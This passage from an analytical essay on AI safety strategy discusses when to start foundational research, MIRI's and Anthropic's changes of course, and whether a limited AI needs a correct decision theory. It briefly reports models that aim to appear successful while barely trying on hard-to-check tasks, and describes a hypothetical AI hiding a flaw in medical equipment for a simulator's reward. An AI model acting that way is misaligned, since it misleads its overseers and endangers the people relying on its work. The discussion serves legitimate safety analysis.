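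The third reply is that we should count the harm from all failures, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the authorities can save only the village, doing so raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000. But it lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so they should obviously save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is a similar case, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent the larger ones.

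The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. If failure is not certain, the expected damage is its probability multiplied by its severity, so a safety measure that halves the probability is worth having unless it more than doubles the severity. The second premise is also weaker when the subject is human extinction. Cappelen and colleagues note that a climber who is high enough to die from a fall loses nothing more by climbing higher, although they think an AI could do even worse things than kill everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome, safety measures can no longer make failure worse once AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, and anything that delays failure is a gain.

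AI has become far more powerful without a failure on the scale they describe. An optimist can take this as a sign that safety work is succeeding, while a pessimist can say that an eventual failure would now do more harm. The record so far is consistent with both views.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not give much reason to single out decision theory. It applies to whatever lets people keep building and selling more powerful AI, and companies have not needed decision theory for that. It applies much better to a guardrail that catches everyday mistakes, which makes a system easier to sell but might still fail on a far more capable one. The argument therefore counts against constrained design at least as much as against foundational theory.

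## The case for avoiding early commitments and acting on later evidence

Whether powerful AI will need a theory of agency or only limits depends on what that AI turns out to be like. An organisation makes an early commitment if it puts most of its effort into one approach before the main evidence is in. It could instead keep several approaches open and choose later. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, a business that rents an office by the year usually pays more per month than one that signs a ten-year lease, but it is freer to move. In AI safety, the main drawback of keeping options open is lost time, because work that starts later may not finish before dangerous systems arrive.

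### Designing tools before the machines exist

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this in the phone call where Tallinn hoped for tripwires. Karnofsky compared such work to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, was in use. Tallinn answered that he put his chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and so felt like someone with a terminal disease. Even if it was too early to build good tools, he thought doing nothing was much worse. This is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show which action to take. Just as a patient without a diagnosis may gain more from tests than from the first available drug, gathering evidence may do more to reduce the risk than building tools early.

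Tallinn also compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later became Anthropic's chief executive, objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky accepted the premise of a bomb but said that none of them knew anything about bombs, so he thought they could not come up with ideas that would help a bomb squad when it arrived.

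In the emails that followed, Karnofsky gave a second reason to wait. He argued that by the time knowledge about advanced AI became useful, somebody would probably have built a narrower tool that could produce the same knowledge far more efficiently. Tallinn objected that Karnofsky could not just assume such a tool and needed a plausible account of how it would come about. Karnofsky answered that there were many, and gave the example of an AI that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level. Tallinn also saw at least a 10% chance that general AI would arrive within two decades, by 2031. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable, and explained that by "far" in the future he had meant that many revolutionary inventions would come first, even if they all came within twenty years.

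Karnofsky's own forecasts show how hard it was to prepare. He struggled to imagine trial and error producing a general intelligence, because the program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to learn in. He expected people to work out the right algorithm and write it themselves. Developers instead trained large neural networks whose workings they do not fully understand. A safety team that spent the next ten years preparing for the program Karnofsky described would have prepared for the wrong kind of system. This supports his advice to wait, but it also casts doubt on his forecast that a helpful tool would arrive first.

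### Which work to do early

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gave a more general account in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later find that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

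These doubts multiply. Say there is a 50% chance that the researcher has picked the right risk, a 50% chance that they have picked the right part of it, a 60% chance that nobody else would have done the work, and a 70% chance that later tools won't make it trivial. The work then keeps 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 10.5% of its value. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

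Four other considerations favour starting early:

- **Course setting** means finding a better direction. The sooner a movement turns, the less effort it wastes.
- **Self-improvement** covers lasting gains in skill or organisation. People usually take a degree at the start of a career because they then have longer to use it.
- **Growth** means attracting more people and money. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
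- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that must follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. He therefore recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct research for later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real or would give the subject academic credibility. One commenter thought these exceptions mattered more than Ord allowed, because a movement needs interesting research to gather around and because people learn things by doing research that they can't learn by planning.

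Ord was least sure about serial depth. His examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, whereas MIRI's case for starting theory decades ahead requires a much longer one. Agent foundations provides some evidence on both sides. Garrabrant and his colleagues published logical induction only two years after MIRI described the problem, but researchers were still working on trust between an agent and its successors in 2025. So few people worked on that second problem that it is hard to tell whether progress was slow because the steps had to be done in order or because there were too few researchers.

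### When waiting is worth it

A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on the slower research. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 25 years from now, with a 0.3 chance that theory is essential and a 0.7 chance that limited design suffices. Design takes two years, while theory takes fifteen because its steps must be done in sequence. An organisation that commits to design today will finish in time, so its probability of success is 0.7. If it commits to theory, that probability is at most 0.5, because the theory has only an even chance of being ready in time.

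The organisation could also wait four years for evidence that identifies the right approach 90% of the time. It would then correctly choose design with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and correctly choose theory with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Let *s*<sub>d</sub> be the chance that late design finishes in time, and *s*<sub>t</sub> the chance that late theory does. If a wrong choice always fails, the organisation succeeds with probability

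*0.63 × s<sub>d</sub> + 0.27 × s<sub>t</sub>*

Design would be ready in year 6, so *s*<sub>d</sub> is 19/20, or 0.95. Theory would not be ready until year 19, so *s*<sub>t</sub> is 6/20, or 0.3. The total is 0.68, slightly worse than the total for committing to design at once.

Now suppose that a few people work on theory while the organisation waits. Extra staff cannot speed up the steps, so a small group may move almost as fast as a large one. Theory would be ready in year 15, which raises *s*<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 and the total to 0.73, making waiting the better choice. Design doesn't need a head start, because the organisation can finish it quickly once it decides to.

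| Assumptions | Commit to design | Wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theory starts only when the evidence arrives | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The same, but the evidence is right 95% of the time | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| A small group works on theory from the start | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| The same, but the evidence reveals a need for theory only half the time | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A small theory group, and only a 0.1 chance that theory is essential | 0.90 | 0.81 |

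Waiting is better than committing when *s*<sub>t</sub> is above about 0.38. In this model, the organisation can put off theory for about two and a half years before waiting loses that advantage. If the theory group takes people away from design, the move is still worthwhile as long as *s*<sub>t</sub> rises by more than about 2.3 percentage points for each point that *s*<sub>d</sub> falls.

The margins are small and depend heavily on the assumption that a finished theory would not work in the cases where limits would have been enough. It might work in those cases too, which would add 0.07 × *s*<sub>t</sub> to the result and almost exactly close the gap in the first row. The last row is less sensitive to this assumption because an organisation that is already 90% sure of the answer gains little by waiting for it.

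### What waiting can cost

The model assumes that the small theory group does good work, but Yudkowsky doubted that people will do so if they don't intend to solve the problem themselves. In the online discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he said that MIRI had to aim at building a friendly AI itself, and that someone who means only to lecture others is exceedingly unlikely to confront the hardest parts of the problem. A group that hedges might similarly prefer questions that look useful whatever happens, and neglect a hard one that matters only if theory is essential. Yudkowsky offered no evidence, but his claim about motivation is plausible. It applies less to a funder, who can hedge by supporting several fully committed groups.

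Carl Shulman replied that later efforts could be much larger and faster. He expected many more researchers to turn to safety as AI came visibly closer. He also argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of not much more than human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, could solve it in under a month. A month at that speed is a hundred years of thinking, so fast AIs could shorten the time needed for even a long chain of steps. Dai objected that an AI can be a powerful optimiser without being able to do philosophy. He also thought that people could check very little of fifty years' work in a month, and that such AIs would probably be better at improving AI than at making it friendly.

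Another disagreement was about whether safety can be added late in a system's development. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt said that the more technical safety research people do in advance, the later they can insert the results into a developer's system. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about fitting a safe architecture onto a finished AI, although he thought some of the AI's parts might be reusable. If he is right, evidence about how the AI works arrives after the best time to use it, whereas on Steinhardt's view, doing research in advance keeps options open.

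The evidence may also come very late. MIRI argued in an earlier fundraising appeal that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change research directions. In the model, if the evidence takes ten years instead of four, *s*<sub>d</sub> falls to 0.65 and the chance of success falls to 0.54, even with a theory group at work throughout.

### MIRI's changes of course

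MIRI, the organisation best known for committing early, has changed direction several times. According to its 2024 strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking.

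MIRI committed to technical research in 2013. Yudkowsky explained to Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser had broader reasons. He thought some strategic insights would come only from trying to build a friendly AI, that technical problems attracted more able people, and that other groups had taken over MIRI's earlier work on strategy and rationality. His reasons resemble Ord's exceptions, since he valued the research partly for the people and information it would bring.

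In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, most of which it kept private. Researchers looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. They wanted a foundation that would be transparent and easy to align from the start. The programme could also employ good engineers, whereas its agent foundations research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In the *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

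Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether the problem was how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. MIRI therefore stopped without knowing why the project had failed, and because it had kept most of the work private, outsiders could do little to help it find out.

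After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and communication its priority in 2023 and announced the change the next year. It had also considered becoming a home for a more diverse set of projects. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than expected. One person at MIRI dissented in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

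MIRI's new strategy also has option value. If governments will not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. Governments could build this without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

By December 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It has been more willing to abandon its commitments than critics might expect, but it has also mostly given up slow theory, the kind of work that suffers most from a late start. If MIRI wins a halt, theorists would get the time they lacked, but only if some people are still working on theory. If a pause might be short or fragile, the researchers who hope to use it should build up their field beforehand, as a commenter on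 the 2024 update argued about brain emulation.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a plan that does not depend on a single forecast of how hard AI safety will be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse and social disruption |
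| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail and help persuade the world to stop |

Anthropic described its research plans as short-term bets that it was willing to change. It wanted better ways to make systems safe and to measure how safe they are. The measurements would be useful in every scenario, and in the pessimistic one they would help convince other people.

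Anthropic's plan is flexible about how hard AI safety will be, but it largely commits to studying the problem through experiments. Anthropic saw a place for theoretical work, but expected safety research grounded in experiments to have the most relevance and impact. The research directions it was most excited about, such as looking inside models and supervising them at scale, concern the trained systems that companies already build. If a theory of agency proves essential, this research is unlikely to produce one, and Anthropic's main response would be to call for a halt.

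Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful AI exists. The fourth row of the worked example shows how this can make waiting worse than committing to design. The evidence there is still right 90% of the time when limits are enough, but it misses half the cases in which theory is essential.

Three years later, people who study the same kinds of model still disagree about how well aligned they are. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he expected the problem to get harder. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that aim to appear successful and seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. These judgements are partly compatible, because a model can be pleasant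 and useful on most tasks and still cut corners where nobody can easily notice. Neither is enough to determine which of Anthropic's scenarios is true.

### Commitments that come with the work

An organisation that puts off choosing a theory of safety still has to hire people and pay for its work. Karnofsky suggested to Tallinn that the Singularity Institute develop products it could sell, such as translation software, because the profits would help and sales would test whether its researchers had unusual insight into AI. Tallinn replied that nobody demands that a cure for a terminal disease have other uses. Sales would have given the Institute quick feedback, but it would also have had to worry about losing customers.

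Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models led it further in this direction. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who fell far behind the frontier could not study either. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. So Anthropic was willing to delay a product for safety, but its competitors' progress affected the length of the delay.

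In 2023 Anthropic also planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a promise suits an organisation that wants to act on later evidence, because it settles in advance what the organisation will do if that evidence is bad. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came to include a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy in February, saying that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, called it the most significant update yet. The news site Firstpost reported that Anthropic had removed the requirement to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

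In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who thought the old policy was obviously unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that it should never have published it and should still answer for breaking its promise. Anthropic changed course in response to what it had learned, as it had said it would in its 2023 plan. But the reasons Firstpost reported concern competitors and governments, not whether Anthropic's models had become safer.

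Later evidence is valuable only if an organisation will act on it. Take the version of the worked example in which a small theory group makes waiting worthwhile, and let *r* be the chance that the organisation really does switch away from design when the evidence tells it to. It then succeeds with probability

*0.63 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.5 × r*

This is above 0.7 only if *r* is greater than about 0.75. Revenue and computing contracts could easily push *r* below that. A company that has signed for five years of computing capacity has to pay for it even during a pause, when its customers may leave for a competitor. Such contracts were not among the reasons Firstpost reported, so the episode does not prove that money drove the decision, but it does show that a company can find a promise to pause too burdensome to keep.

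A charity has fewer obligations to customers, but it depends on donors. When MIRI held its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, it did not know how many past supporters would pay for policy and communication work. It raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, towards a goal of $6 million, and more than half of its roughly 350 donors were new. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI tries to hold two years' spending in reserve, which lets it change plans without first persuading its donors. Its new public position may be harder to change, because Yudkowsky and Soares have published a bestselling book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If MIRI later decided that limited AI was safe enough, it would have to reconcile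 that view with the book's title.

### Portfolios and broad timelines

Funders can keep options open while each group commits fully to its own approach. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the world needed a variety of research teams and tactics. Shulman pointed out that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will not invent one, but many are still worth funding. In the worked example, a field with enough people to run full programmes of both theory and design from the start would succeed with probability 0.63 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.765, even if developers used the same imperfect evidence to choose between the results, compared with 0.73 for a single organisation that waits.

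Real grants only partly follow this pattern. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, although Dewey, its own programme officer, had doubted that HRAD was the best approach while still seeing reasons to fund some of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI's research that year, and in 2025 it offered the $1.6 million in matching funds, when MIRI was doing mostly policy and communication. A funder that keeps backing the same organisation can end up supporting a different strategy. If it wants to keep theory in its portfolio, it has to notice the change and find other theorists. ARIA adjusted its portfolio more directly when it cancelled a planned competition and moved the money to proof-writing tools.

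How much slow work a portfolio should contain depends on when powerful AI will arrive. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that experts disagree so much that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates. His own median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost upon us, so a government that waits for it to clear will have only the bluntest responses left. One of the common mistakes listed in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

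Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society should prepare more for AI arriving soon. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, including foundational research and founding new fields. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance of being too late.

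Ord's emphasis has changed since 2014, when he wanted to leave most direct research for later. He now points out that safety work is probably more neglected today than it will be in future, which makes an early contribution more valuable. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, reports that Ord also sees special advantages in work aimed at short timelines, because it is more concrete and more neglected. Ord therefore favours a balanced portfolio. Balance need not mean equal shares, and the interview also describes it as a mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that does the most good. A funder who accepted this would keep funding some theorists only if their theory had a reasonable chance of being useful to the people who build AI.

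## Does a limited AI need a correct decision theory?

Decision theory would matter to AI developers if an AI with good goals could still lose badly because of how it makes choices. In a 2018 Facebook discussion, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen doubted that this was a serious danger. He put the chance of an "existential win" above 99% if people built a superintelligent AI that shared their goals and followed causal decision theory. He agreed with MIRI on almost everything else, so he asked whether anyone could explain why such an AI would fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with an example from bargaining.

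### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, groups lowball offers with Newcomb's problem because in both, other agents resemble the player or can predict its reasoning.

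A CDT agent that receives an offer of one cent will accept it, because the offer has already been made and refusing would only lose the cent. An LDT proposer that can predict this will offer one cent and keep $9.99. The CDT agent does no better as the proposer. An LDT responder can adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9.99, and a CDT proposer that foresees the refusal will offer $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than keeping nothing.

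The CDT agent may understand that a player with a reputation for refusing bad deals would get better ones. But when it chooses, it treats the other side's policy as fixed, just as it treats the contents of Newcomb's boxes. It therefore can't use the defence Yudkowsky suggested for commitment races, which is to accept an unfair deal only some of the time. It accepts every such deal, because each one gains it a cent.

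Two superintelligent AIs might divide between them most of the resources that humanity could ever use. If the AI acting for humanity got 0.1% when it could have had half, humanity would lose nearly all of its share. That could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, although 0.1% of such vast resources might still support a great many good lives.

### Son-of-CDT

Someone who accepts causal decision theory need not build an AI that follows it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates the question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to implement one in an AI. In Newcomb's problem, a person who thinks it rational to take both boxes can still want to build an AI that takes only one. If a predictor is going to examine the AI, building it that way causes her to fill the opaque box.

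A CDT agent can reason in the same way about its own replacement. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a CDT agent that can code a new agent and expects it to face Newcomb's problem will write one that differs from itself. "Son-of-CDT" is the name for whatever agent it would write.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. If the predictor examines the new code at 8 a.m., the code affects her prediction, so the agent writes a successor that takes one box and can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. But if she examined the old agent at 6 a.m., the opaque box is already full or empty, so the agent sees no reason to leave $1,000 behind and writes a successor that takes both boxes. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *can you control the past* noted that this happens even if the predictor can foresee the rewriting, and concluded that a CDT agent cannot really fix itself. The exact time of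 the prediction matters less than whether the new code can affect it. If the predictor makes her prediction at noon from a copy of the agent that she took at 6 a.m., the successor will still take both boxes.

MIRI's researchers described a blackmail case with the same structure. A blackmailer has a copy of an AI's original code and will release a damaging virus only if he predicts that the AI will pay him to stop it. The AI could rewrite itself so that it never pays. But the blackmailer bases his prediction on the old code, so a CDT agent thinks the change would not affect his prediction and would only prevent it from stopping the virus if he released it. It therefore stays willing to pay. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus.

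Yudkowsky thought a rival could exploit Son-of-CDT in the ultimatum game as thoroughly as it could exploit CDT itself. Suppose a CDT agent is choosing between two successors, and the one it chooses will have to make an offer to an LDT rival. The table shows what each successor would get.

| | Rival insists on $9.99 | Rival settles for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor gives in to the rival's demand | $0.01 | $5 |
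| Successor never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

The CDT agent considers one column at a time. Whichever policy the rival has, a successor that gives in does at least as well as one that doesn't, so the agent builds one that gives in. An LDT agent would compare the $0.01 in the top row with the $5 in the bottom row, because it expects the rival to insist on $9.99 only if the successor will give in. According to Yudkowsky, a CDT agent can still pass this weakness on to its successor, however long it examines its own design.

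Cohen asked whether the first superintelligent AI could foresee being exploited and replace itself with an unexploitable agent before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that an LDT rival would ignore the attempt and still refuse anything below $9.99.

Yudkowsky's answer assumes a rival that settles on demanding $9.99 because of what it predicts about the original agent. If the rival appeared later and set its policy by studying the successor's code, the code would affect the policy, and a CDT agent would have an ordinary causal reason to write a successor that refuses such demands. Yudkowsky's rival would get nothing from a successor that refused, so its demand works only if the CDT agent expects the rival to stick to it, much as in a commitment race. When another participant, Christopher Leong, asked for a paper on how LDT agents could carry out the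 exploit, Yudkowsky pointed to an introduction to logical decision theories. His argument is plausible for rivals that decide independently of the successor, but he didn't prove that every descendant of a CDT agent would lose.

### Who counts as a descendant

Cohen also doubted that a rival could tell which agents to exploit. A CDT agent can create other agents in many ways, and a fuller version of his argument shows that the obvious definitions of "descendant" are far too broad.

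| Who counts as a descendant | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent | Some humans have been causal decision theorists, so every future AI counts |
| Any later agent with similar goals | Those people had human goals, so every AI with human-like goals counts |
| Any agent that a CDT agent made on purpose, and any agent that those agents made on purpose | An LDT agent counts if one of its engineers, or an engineer's parent, was a causal decision theorist |

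Under any of these definitions, a rival that bullied the descendants of CDT agents would probably also bully a human-built LDT agent, so choosing LDT would offer no protection. A commenter in a separate discussion pointed out that a rival could just as easily threaten the descendants of any other kind of agent.

Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen thought it could be almost any algorithm, because the best successor depends on facts such as which rivals it is likely to face.

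Linda Linsefors, who also took part, asked how the rival would know the successor's history. The successor might hide its origins or at least leave the rival unsure. Suppose the rival thinks the successor will pay $9.99 with probability *p* and otherwise no more than $5. Insisting on $9.99 is worth $9.99 × *p* on average, while settling is worth $5. The rival should insist only if *p* is above about 50%, so the successor does not have to hide its origins completely.

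Cohen's objection is strong when the rival cares who built the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves exclude such cases when they compare decision theories, because they count a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent does in it. A rival that responds to behaviour is more worrying, but it also gives a CDT agent more reason to build a successor that behaves differently. The remaining part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns rivals whose policies the successor's code cannot influence.

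Cohen's simpler objection was that a better decision theory adds nothing once people know how to build an AI that can prevent anything able to challenge it from being built. Cohen argued that if the first superintelligent AI has no limits, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent such challengers. If it has limits, it brings about an existential win only if it can still prevent them.

This is his best argument, but it covers only rivals that people might build, not those already out of the AI's reach. One critic of the fuller case cared about cooperation with similar agents in parts of a multiverse that no signal can reach. A CDT agent would never attempt this, and neither would its successors. If most of the value people could create lies there, the loss would be enormous. The reply was that people should first work out how to avoid destroying the real world, and that even 0.1% of the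 resources for AI safety seemed a lot to spend on this possibility. That order is reasonable for anyone mainly concerned with human extinction.

### Running a limited AI on CDT

Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should build an LDT agent. He thought the first very capable AI should do one bounded job that stops the next, unaligned AI, which someone else might build three months later, from destroying the world. He allowed that a CDT agent could plausibly do this if it:

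- thought only about a limited range of things near it in space, time and probability;
- was not superintelligent in every field;
- could not freely modify itself, so that it kept these limits.

He considered CDT unsuitable for ambitious plans such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. But he advised against trying that with a first AI anyway.

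The limit on probability is the least obvious. Suppose an AI that designs medical equipment thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a distant superintelligence is simulating it. The simulator would reward it for hiding a flaw in the design, and the AI values that reward ten million times as much as doing the job properly. An AI that simply maximises expected value adds the flaw, because doing so has an expected value of 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10, while doing the job properly is worth only 1. An agent with a better decision theory might refuse, because nobody gains by making such offers to agents that ignore them. A task-limited AI can avoid the problem by never considering far-fetched theories about distant minds.

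Designers who had never thought about agents that simulate one another would be unlikely to add such a limit. This was Yudkowsky's reason for studying LDT before building a CDT agent with a limited task. He argued that someone who writes the most sophisticated program they can won't be clever enough to debug it, so designers should understand a theory one step beyond the one they use. His example was sorting a list, where quicksort is usually faster than mergesort but can be very slow on some lists. Yudkowsky would put more trust in a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug than in one who chose mergesort because they thought it was the best method they could grasp.

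The argument gives good reason to learn what existing theories imply about bargaining and simulation. It gives weaker reason to look for a complete theory, because a designer can know enough to keep an AI out of a situation without knowing what the ideal agent would do there. People disagreed about this years later, in an online discussion where Wei Dai reposted the exchange. One participant thought that predicting which decision theories AIs will use requires only basic facts about those theories. Another replied that intelligent people still dispute the supposedly basic points, that nobody has described them formally, and that disagreements about AI often depend on them. The second participant no longer thought the subject worth their own time, because a quick breakthrough seemed unlikely, but guessed that it would have seemed worth considerable effort in MIRI's situation 15 years earlier.

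Functional decision theory (FDT) is also hard to study further while its main step is missing. An agent using it has to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which amounts to supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under this supposition, which they acknowledge is the main open question. In the fuller version of Cohen's case, the lack of a fully defined FDT agent is one more reason to build a CDT agent.

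### Why an AI might not repair its own theory

The later discussion began with a question about the Singularity Institute's early priorities. Its researchers expected the first advanced AI to find and replace its many flawed parts on its way to superintelligence, so the question was why it would not also repair its decision theory.

Yudkowsky answered that decision theory has more than one fixed point, where a fixed point is a design that an agent sees no further reason to change. An AI with a bad memory can tell that a better memory would help, whatever it wants to achieve. But an AI needs some standard to judge a new decision theory, and a CDT agent that uses its present theory as the standard will approve Son-of-CDT and reject LDT. A decision theory resembles a goal in this respect, since an AI with the wrong goal does not acquire the right one by getting better at planning.

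One participant went further and argued that decision theories are probably more like values than like beliefs about the world. Intelligent beings would then have no reason to end up with the same one, and an agent that began with CDT would end up different from one that began with evidential decision theory. The participant suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible", meaning they would avoid acting on a decision theory that people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out which one to accept.

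Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with their copies. It largely does. A CDT agent that expects to meet copies of itself will rewrite itself to cooperate with them, as long as the rewriting causally affects the copies' choices. It won't rewrite itself to cooperate with a copy so far away that no signal can travel between them.

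The objector accepted that convergence would be incomplete but compared it to convergence in beliefs. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and one person gives the biased coin a 10% probability while another gives it 90%. If 40 tosses produce 30 heads, their probabilities rise to about 95% and 99.9%. But someone who started at zero will stay there however often the coin lands heads. The objector guessed that decision theories fall into similar classes, and that in practice all real minds would end up in the same one, but was not confident of this. Both sides expect agents to agree about copies they can influence, so their disagreement is limited to the cases in which Son-of-CDT differs from LDT.

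Language models provide some evidence, though not about superintelligences. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites a December 2024 paper in which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. In the post's own tests, models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion case, the combination that functional decision theory recommends. This apparent convergence is not independent agreement, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

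Training can also push a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. In the 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

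Suppose half of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator then faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07 points, while a defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection, even though each would score 1 if all 16 always cooperated and 0 if all always defected.

Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 of its answers. The researchers stress that the set-up was very simplified and that companies are unlikely to train their products on exactly this game. A model's stated opinion may also differ from what it would do in a serious negotiation.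 Still, the result fits the comparison with values better than it fits automatic convergence, because brief training changed the model's view without giving it a new argument for CDT.

### Dai's case for metaphilosophy

Dai thought the Institute should have wanted the first AI to solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. A person who gives up CDT after reading about Newcomb's problem has usually weighed the arguments and found those against CDT stronger, rather than calculated that changing their mind would have the best causal consequences. An AI that could do the same might escape the fixed point that traps a pure CDT agent, because Yudkowsky's argument against self-repair applies only to an AI that judges every change by the theory it already has.

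On this view, knowing how to do philosophy correctly matters more than having any particular decision theory. Any theory people devise may contain a flaw that other agents can exploit, so Dai wanted an AI to use its superhuman computing power to look for such flaws before acting on a theory. He called it potentially dangerous to use that much computation for anything except philosophy.
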